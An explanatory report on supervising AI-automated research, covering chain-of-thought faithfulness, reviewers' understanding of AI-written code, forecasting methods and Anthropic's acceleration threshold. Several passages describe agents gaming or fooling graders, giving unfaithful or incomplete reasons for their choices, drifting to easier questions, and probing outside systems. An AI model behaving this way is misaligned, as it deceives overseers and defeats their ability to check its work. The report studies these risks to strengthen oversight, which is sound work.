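Du and Chung (2026) report a more favourable result in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, which tests their own system, Station, where six agents choose their own research directions. Given the main questions from three published papers but not the findings, the agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, against 15.4% for a rival system built on OpenAI's Codex. The models may have been trained on these papers, a risk that Kirgis and colleagues avoided, but that alone would not explain Station's lead over rivals that used some of the same models.

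Part of Station's success came from a supervising agent that made the others stick to a direction for a minimum period, and from regular prompts to reconsider whether the work was worthwhile. Removing both lowered recovery on one task from 75.8% to 57.9%. So agents may give up too early partly because of how people set them up.

Du and Chung saw agents spend considerable effort on directions that human researchers found uninteresting. They warn of a streetlight effect, in which agents pursue easier questions and then justify them as important. In one task, the agents were supposed to study how a type of neural network represents time, but they often worked on improving the network's memory performance and paid less attention to how it remembered and forgot. A supervisor who saw only rising performance could miss that the agents had moved away from the original question.

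### Are an agent's stated reasons its real ones?

So far the lead has relied on the agent to report why it chose an experiment. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. A common test is to plant a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others (not the agent transparency study) in which reasoning models that followed a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

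Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also whether Y is greater than X. The paper also describes chains of thought that leave out important parts of a decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the model did. An incomplete account may be harder to notice than a false one, because nothing in it is wrong.

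More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence that models can go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's working notes from planning a difficult experiment may therefore be more informative than a justification it writes afterwards. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly cites a finding that internal reasoning may be more faithful than what a model shows its users. Laboratories should keep the original reasoning for this reason and link it to the decision record.

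Nobody has a single reliable figure for how often agents misreport their reasons. *Lie to Me* notes that different measures of faithfulness give different results on the same data. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of agents in a social simulation, the measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the stated decision. The agents generally did what they said they would, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. So a supervisor should check whether the agent's evidence supports its choice, even if she believes the agent is candid.

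Longer explanations may not help a supervisor. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that elaborate reasoning made a model's errors harder for people to detect. OpenAI has also reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable, meaning that the model's reasoning is a less dependable guide to what it is doing.

The lead can test a stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, describes the general method of altering the factors a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Agent 12 said it rejected more hard problems because they would exceed the computing quota. The lead could replay the choice with a larger quota, and repeat this perhaps ten times because agents' answers vary. If the agent still rejected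 the hard problems every time, the quota probably wasn't the deciding reason. Replaying a choice takes far fewer resources than rerunning an experiment, but she could still do it only for important decisions, and an agent that recognised the test might behave differently.

The supervisor can make many decisions without knowing the agent's real reason. She can use the repeats, the unused problems and the solutions she reads to decide whether to merge partial credit, and these are equally good evidence whatever led the agent to the idea. The real reason matters more when she has to decide what else the agent may do. If it proposed partial credit because it had noticed that the grader was easy to fool, it may exploit the same weakness in other runs, and she wouldn't learn this from good results in this one.

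### What laboratories disclose about agents' reasons

Anthropic's published account of its automated research reports how often its models choose well but doesn't describe any system for recording their reasons. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack show that the company keeps transcripts of agents' reasoning, at least for the work it reviewed. A transcript may well contain the reason for a research choice, but many are too long for a research lead to read. It is unclear from these documents whether either company also keeps decision records that a lead could use.

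Smaller projects have published more detail. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a research agent keeps records that it can add to but not rewrite. It must save its plans and its reasons for selecting a topic before it runs the experiments that use them. It also lists the evidence for each claim and marks claims that did not come from a planned test as exploratory. These records would let a reviewer check whether the agent had changed its question after seeing the results.

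A survey cited in *K-Dense BYOK* found no shared scheme for what an agent's run should record, so frontier laboratories have no common format to adopt. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep completed records private, because a list of rejected alternatives would save a competitor many experiments. But a company could publish its blank form and the share of merged changes for which somebody had completed the relevant parts before the run began. Neither would reveal what the research was about.

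## Do the people who approve AI-run research understand it today?

A completed decision record shows that somebody wrote down a reason for an experiment, but not that the person who signed the record understood the reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that no frontier laboratory has published measures of how well people understand what its agents produce. The available evidence comes from experiments with programmers, records of code review and remarks by a few employees. Only the experiments test understanding directly, and none involved people who supervise AI research.

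### Experiments that tested understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

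The quiz covered debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library, all of which a person needs to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the study gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01). If scores followed a normal distribution, the average person with the assistant did worse than about 77% of those without it. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster.

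The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. A likely reason is that the median participant without AI hit three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the median participant with AI hit only one. Debugging is also the tested skill closest to what a research lead needs when an agent's experiment has gone wrong and the agent hasn't noticed.

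Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. But the last group shows that a person can delegate writing code and still understand it.

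Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the test. In their first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% did. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A laboratory that tested its own staff would face the same problem, since its researchers use AI all day.

The results apply only partly to experts. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, but all of them were new to Trio. The study shows that experienced programmers may learn less about something new when AI helps them, but it does not show that they lose what they already know. A research lead will probably still understand a grader she wrote herself a month ago. She is more like the participants when an agent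 builds a grader with a method she has never used.

The study was also short. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, were paid a flat fee, and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less from the user, but they did not test this.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI did worse in the final round, though some of the difference may be due to who chose to ask. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no such harm. Beginners who had trained with a code generator later did about as well without it as other beginners. After a week they did slightly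 better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A laboratory can't tell from the quality of its finished work whether the people who approved it understand it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study that followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces, Yao (2026) points out that two programmers may produce the same AI-assisted work even though only one has gained the skill behind it. Similarly, two research leads could merge the same good change even though only one could explain why it works.

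### What records of code review show

Code review provides less direct evidence, but it covers far more people. A reviewer has to understand a change to judge it, so a drop in review could mean fewer people understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects run by 224 organisations, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes a quarter. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

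They counted a change as AI-assisted if it carried a visible trace, such as the footer that Claude Code adds. But OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves no such trace by default, so the 17% of changes with a trace in the second quarter of 2026 is a minimum. The other changes probably include much AI-written code.

The table leaves out 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk. The figures per reviewed change are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

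| Measure | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| The same, weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

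Review comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for changes without detected AI and to 36% of that rate for AI-assisted changes. Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI-assisted changes in early 2024, so both percentages use the same baseline. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

The share of changes that a person reviewed is more reassuring. It stayed near 80% throughout for changes without detected AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. A simple count of changes can mislead because very busy projects dominate it. Suppose two people merge 900 AI-assisted changes without review, while 50 people on another project merge 100 and review them all. Only 10% of the changes are reviewed,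 but 50 of the 52 people work on a project that reviews every change.

The weighted figure better reflects what a typical contributor's project does, while the simple count better measures how much code nobody else read. The simple count matters because unread code can do damage even if few people wrote it.

People reviewed the bulk accounts' changes much less often, and the share they reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to about 20% in June 2026. These accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. However, in projects active throughout, people still reviewed about 44% of the bulk changes in June 2026, so newer or less regularly active projects account for much of the fall. Bodkin and colleagues defined bulk accounts only by volume and did not check whether AI wrote the accounts' changes.

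Comments per line are a weak measure of understanding, partly because changes have become longer. A typical reviewed change without detected AI was about 65% longer in June 2026 than in early 2024, and it drew about 24% fewer comments. So most of the fall in comments per line came from longer changes. Some of the extra length may need no discussion, since the line count includes generated files and code copied from elsewhere. AI-assisted changes drew as many comments each as the others, but fewer per line because they were longer.

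Length doesn't explain everything, because a reviewer who leaves the same number of comments on twice as much code may well have read it less closely. But comments are a poor measure of understanding. A reviewer may understand a change fully and have nothing to add, or leave five comments about variable names and miss that the code tests the wrong thing. She may also have discussed the change in a meeting, or let an automated reviewer handle the small faults she used to point out. Even in 2026, at least 74% of changes outside the bulk accounts had no inline human comment, so it was normal for a change to get none. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a fall in such measures nor a stable figure proves how well reviewers understand the code.

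### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using the company's internal records of 196,212 code changes. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The company met the target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

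Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. In Bodkin and colleagues' public projects, the share of ordinary changes that people reviewed stayed about the same. The company's explicit target may explain some of the difference, since the company measured progress by counting merged changes, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

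The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps people had been reviewing changes that didn't need it, or the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. Problems may also appear later, when a developer has to repair code that nobody knows well.

A flat rate of reversals would be less reassuring in AI research. Customers complain when a product breaks, but a flawed experiment may run without errors and produce a plausible number, and nobody reverses it unless somebody understands it well enough to doubt the result. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ from this company in their staff and their work, so its experience is more useful as a warning about output targets than as an estimate of what researchers at those two companies understand.

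Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also said that the number, size and quality of AI-assisted changes added to the burden of review. They said this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

### What people inside the laboratories have said

A few employees of frontier laboratories have described their own work, and Bodkin and colleagues quote three of them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. He said his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code any more.

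Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X as roon, wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another copy had produced. He said this was recent, and thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

The third quotation comes from Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. An unnamed employee described days when everything breaks for reasons they don't understand and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

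These statements are testimony, not measurements. Selsam knows his own habits first-hand, but his claim about researchers in general is an opinion, made in a statement about AI risk. The Anthropic employee was describing only some days. Bodkin and colleagues chose all three quotations to support their case for stricter checks. But Anthropic itself published its employee's remark, in a report that also described how much work its models were doing, so the remark is hard to dismiss as an outsider's attack.

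All three describe a loss of contact with the work, but none describes an experiment that somebody approved without understanding it. A researcher can stop reading code and still know what an experiment tests, just as a laboratory head may understand a chemical reaction without watching it. But she has to trust somebody's account of what the code does. If that account comes from a model, as Selsam and roon suggest it often does, her knowledge of the experiment depends on how good the model's summary is.

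*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. It surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. In 36.9% of cases they described work that had been beyond their reach, and many said they had learned new skills in the process. They also wrote down knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that agents could follow it. Having to spell out what counts as a good result may help a person understand it better. However, the survey asked about benefits, and these developers don't supervise frontier AI research.

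Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research, but people can direct an experiment and still misunderstand its result.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

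Mitchell and colleagues describe this happening on two timescales. Within a working day, an agent asks for approval so often that the person gradually stops reading the requests. Over months, people who no longer do the work themselves get less practice at weighing evidence and finding faults, so they rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

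They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. A tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so a model trained on her approvals may learn to write more of them. Her next decision then becomes harder because the summaries leave out the information she would need to object.

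The argument about tired supervisors is easier to accept because it fits long experience with automation in other fields. The claim of lasting decline has weaker support. Much of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Nobody seems to have followed AI researchers for a year to see whether their judgement got worse. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk but don't show that it has already happened.

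They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise a series of actions as it carries them out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This shows that adapting will be harder, but people may still manage it. Experienced users of Claude Code have at least changed how they supervise, approving fewer steps but interrupting more often.

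A more direct reply is that delegating detail frees attention for judgement. A research lead who no longer has to fix a data loader can spend that time considering whether the experiment is worth running. Developers in the *Level Up!* survey gave some support to this, reporting that AI deals with low-level issues and so lets reviewers concentrate on other things. Choudhuri likewise argues that developers' judgement can improve alongside AI's skill, provided they keep checking its work and learning from it.

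Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this. They treat expert attention as scarce and want to reserve it for decisions that need a person. For example, software could check the properties that require no judgement, and an agent could finish a whole piece of work before presenting it, so that the supervisor sees related actions together. They also want the supervisor to record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and to do the underlying task regularly without AI.

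Whether delegation helps depends first on how people use the time it saves. Suppose agents save the lead ten hours of coding a week, and her team uses the extra capacity to add 50 runs. If each run takes 12 minutes to check, checking them takes up all ten hours. The company that He and colleagues studied used much of its added capacity to produce more code. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

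It also depends on whether a research lead can still judge results well without knowing the details of the work. Some details don't matter to her, such as the syntax of a plotting command, but people often learn where a method fails by watching it fail. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the participants who ran into more errors did better on the debugging questions. A lead whose agents repair every failed run without showing her may have more time to judge the final result but know less about what could be wrong with it. She could keep some of that knowledge by occasionally writing a grader herself, or by working through a failed run each week before she sees the agent's explanation.

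### What laboratories measure instead

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much their agents produce, how often the agents succeed and how often people step in. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest of these to a measure of understanding, but it counts typing "try again" after a crash the same way as pointing out that the agent is testing the wrong hypothesis.

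Anthropic's automation index has a similar gap, since work can count as led by Claude even if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and pushing towards the fourth. On the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run while people steer by intent and look only at exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check that anyone understands the results.

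They also found no laboratory that publishes figures on its documentation or on how closely it matches what the software does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a threshold on its published measures that would make it slow down. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the laboratories' researchers understand little, because outsiders would see much the same thing even if staff could explain every merged change.

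Bodkin and colleagues suggest that laboratories use the transcripts they already keep to measure how often and for how long people inspect agents' output, how precisely they specify the work, and how far they question what an agent has done. Nobody has yet tried most of these measures, and a researcher could still spend an hour looking at an experiment and misunderstand it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which researchers would have to explain their work to an independent auditor without AI help.

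## What must a supervisor foresee about where the research is heading?

A research lead needs projection as well as comprehension, because most of her decisions take effect later. If she merges a change into the training recipe this week, a model trained with it might be ready in two months, and agents built on that model might then run later experiments.

### Three things to forecast

A supervisor of automated research has to forecast the results of the next experiments, the abilities and behaviour of the next model, and changes in the pipeline.

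| What she forecasts | The forecast she needs | How far ahead | The decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next experiments | How likely each proposed change is to raise scores on unused problems, and by roughly how much | Days to a few weeks | Which runs get computing power |
| The model | What it will be able to do, and what it will tend to do when it has tools and nobody is watching | Weeks to months, starting before training | Whether to start or continue training, and which safeguards must be ready first |
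| The pipeline | How fast it will work, which decisions agents will make, and whether reviewers will keep up | Six months to a year | How many reviewers to hire, which permissions to grant, and whether to slow down |

The forecast has to come early enough to act on. Suppose a monitor for a new kind of agent takes four months to build, and the lead expects the agents in six, so she has two months to spare. If the pipeline's pace doubles, the agents arrive in three months and work for a month without the monitor. This can happen even if she correctly forecast what the agents could do, because she misjudged the pipeline's speed.

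### Predicting which experiments will work

Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how well people and models predict the results of AI research. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and combined it with software that looked up related papers. The separate 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the model's original training data ended, so the answers couldn't have been in that data.

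On pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the 25 human experts, who did no better than chance. Over the full test set, the system reached 77%. Models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance even when given the same papers to read. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time. This is probably the most relevant figure for a laboratory, since its next experiments are unpublished too.

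A forecast of that quality is useful but misses a lot. Suppose 10 of the lead's 200 proposed changes would help, and she has computing power to test only 50. If she picked at random, she would test two or three of the ten. If she used a system that can tell a helpful change from a useless one 64% of the time, and its ratings of both kinds follow normal curves of the same width, its top 50 would include about four of the ten. She would still leave about six helpful changes untested, without knowing which.

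In Anthropic's 2026 test of choosing the next research step, newer models beat researchers only at moments when the researcher had taken a detour, though they may do better than older ones.

Writing down forecasts before a run also helps the lead notice mistakes. If she expects partial credit to gain half a point and it gains three, either the experiment has a fault or she has misunderstood how the method works.

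### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Before a laboratory spends months of computing power on a large model, it can train several small ones and extend the trend. The method works best for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As training uses more computing power, loss often falls along a curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

C is the computing power used in training. The constant a sets how much loss there is to remove, b sets how quickly it goes, and c is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. Researchers choose the three constants to fit the small runs. Suppose they measure C in multiples of the smallest run and find that a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1.5:

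| Computing power (C) | C^(−0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

They could train the first three models and forecast the fourth. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the part of the loss above 1.5 by about a fifth. Three runs are the minimum, because the curve has three constants, and three points fix them exactly but leave none to check the fit. An error of 0.01 in the third run's loss would also make the forecast for the fourth wrong by about 0.025.

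According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used this method to accurately predict the finished model's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But all those runs used the same training method. Agents that improve the training method every week may change a, b and c, so a curve fitted in March may not describe a model trained in June.

Task abilities are harder to extrapolate than loss. Loss is an average over a lot of text, while a task may need many steps to go right in a row. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 95% per step, it completes the task about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. The lead may know that the next model's loss will be 2.00 without knowing whether the model will get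 95% or 99% of steps right.

Supervisors may also lack a test on which to make the forecast. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each benchmark, so researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Supervisors can't forecast a future model's score on a test that hasn't been written yet. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's test suite, which made it hard to tell how much better it was than earlier models or whether an apparent acceleration was real. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

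Dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do, are even harder to predict. They depend heavily on what training rewards, and there is no standard curve for them. Trends from small models can also be misleading. A small model that can't find a flaw in its grader will never exploit one, so the rate of exploitation would stay at zero until a model was capable enough to find a flaw.

Rare behaviour is also hard to foresee. If an agent never leaves its task in 300 test sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300 cases over 30,000 working sessions.

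A supervisor can sometimes extrapolate a disposition that is already growing, as the probing of outside systems was in one of OpenAI's training runs.

### When only the proxy score rises

Suppose the lead's 40 agents have worked on the recipe for six weeks. The proxy score has risen from 60 to 72, or two points a week. She also has a held-out measure, a separate set of problems that the agents never see and nobody uses to choose changes. The score on those problems has risen from 58 to 59.

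If the supervisor looked only at the proxy, she would forecast a score of 84 after another six weeks. The held-out measure suggests about 60 on the problems she cares about. The gap between the two scores has grown from 2 points to 13, so the pipeline may be converging on a model that is good particularly at the proxy test.

She should first check how precise the held-out measure is. If it is accuracy on 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The true gain could then plausibly be anywhere from −5 to +7 points. Chance could hide a moderate improvement but is very unlikely to hide a 12-point one.

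Several explanations remain. The agents may have kept changes that happened to suit the test problems, or some of those problems may have leaked into the training data. The model may have learned to write answers that fool the grader. It may really have improved, but only at the kind of problem in the proxy. Or the held-out measure may be so hard, or so badly built, that even a much better model would score barely higher on it.

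The lead can tell these apart by comparing the models from week 0 and week 6. She has experts regrade both models' answers to the old problems, and has the usual grader score both models' answers to new problems of the same kind. She also runs the held-out measure on two other models, one of which she knows is much stronger.

| Explanation | Old problems, expert grading | New problems, usual grader | Held-out measure on the known pair |
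|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe fits the test problems, or they leaked | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Clear difference |
| The model fools the grader | Gain shrinks | Gain remains | Clear difference |
| The improvement is real but narrow | Gain remains | Gain remains | Clear difference |
| The held-out measure is insensitive | Gain remains | Gain remains | Little difference |

More than one explanation may be true. If expert grading cuts the 12-point gain to 4, fooling the grader probably accounts for about 8 points, and the other 4 still need an explanation. Searching the training data would help distinguish leaked problems from changes that happened to suit the test.

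The explanations lead to different forecasts for the full-size model. If the recipe merely fits the test problems, the laboratory will probably waste computing power on a model no better than the last one. If the model is learning to fool graders, a larger model may do so more skilfully, and perhaps on other automatically graded work. The lead should stop merging changes until she has the results, since each merge spreads the problem to other teams.

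She also has to limit how often she uses the held-out measure. Once she starts choosing changes because they raise it, it becomes a second proxy, and she will need a new set of held-out problems.

### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will take stronger precautions. Most thresholds concern what one model can do, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research also covers the company's rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast, making two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate in one year.

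Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

Zinner explains why the policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind those models is finished, so a company that waits for the scores decides late. In a share filing on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in another on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

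When Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, it said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was based on a trend rather than on that model alone. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. An outsider could later judge whether the precautions were useful but would struggle to tell whether the forecast was right.

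### What METR could measure

METR had already asked Anthropic for better forecasting evidence in its May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low, but found the report's evidence too weak to show it. Much of that evidence came from a staff survey with too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR recommended adding more leading indicators, which change before the finished models do.

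METR then studied the work much more closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and, between 12 August and 29 October, had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company. According to METR's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in training methods, computing power, headcount and spending on agents.

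The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen about 29 points a year since, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. (On the original index, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.) The newer pace is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

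The interval leaves out some uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its earlier progress, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to these benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case 1.4 is too low.

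Unreleased models also raised the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR saw three that finished training between July and October. These newer models account for most of the difference between 1.9 and the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic gave in a recent system card. A forecaster who saw only public releases would have been working from older information.

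METR's estimate is not precise enough to show whether the acceleration has crossed a threshold of exactly two. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, but also that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the October evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the unredacted report.

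The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is a judgement, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions include the reasons for that judgement and the company's forecasts for future models, which someone checking the company's projections would most want to see. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

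METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. The company's supervisors therefore have an outside estimate of their pace but no outside assessment of whether their safety work is keeping up.

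### From faster researchers to a faster laboratory

A supervisor may notice that her staff work faster well before any index shows it, so it is tempting to forecast the company's pace from their productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough method:

progress in algorithms = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

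Both quantities are multiples of what the company had before. If staff do everything four times faster with the same computing power, algorithms improve about 2.15 times faster. In this model, algorithms account for roughly two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress is about 1.75 times faster. To double the overall pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times faster.

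Cotra gets a higher figure of about ten. She treats staff time and computing power as equally important, so doubling or tripling progress in algorithms takes four to nine times as much work from staff, and she then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. According to Redwood Research, the model that the AI Futures Project uses implies about eight, while Anthropic has said it would need roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it observed, which would be about 40.

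A supervisor who relied on the estimate of 5.3 would therefore expect a doubling long before one who relied on 40. Anthropic's staff guessed in Slack polls that their speed-up was 12 times, which Redwood Research's formula converts to almost three times the old pace, at the top of METR's range. But the formula requires a speed-up in everything the staff do, including meetings and thinking, and people can be 12 times faster at tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand.

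### A single jump or a loop

METR's finding surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds itself up. Globaia reports that three months before the finding, even the group's most bullish member had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasters couldn't see Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic could, but it says it has missed an acceleration before.

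Future progress is harder to predict, and the present data fit two possibilities. The pace may have risen only once and may now stay at about double, in which case 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate. Or better models may keep speeding up the research that produces better models. In that case, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress in 2027, with some chance of much more.

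More scores should help to distinguish steady progress from faster progress. At a steady 29 points a year, AECI would rise by about 14.5 points in six months. If the pace averaged 50% faster, it would rise by about 22. That seven-point difference may be large enough to recognise, unless the benchmarks become saturated first, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated. Waiting for the scores also takes six months, about as long as it might take to hire and train the reviewers that the faster pipeline would need.

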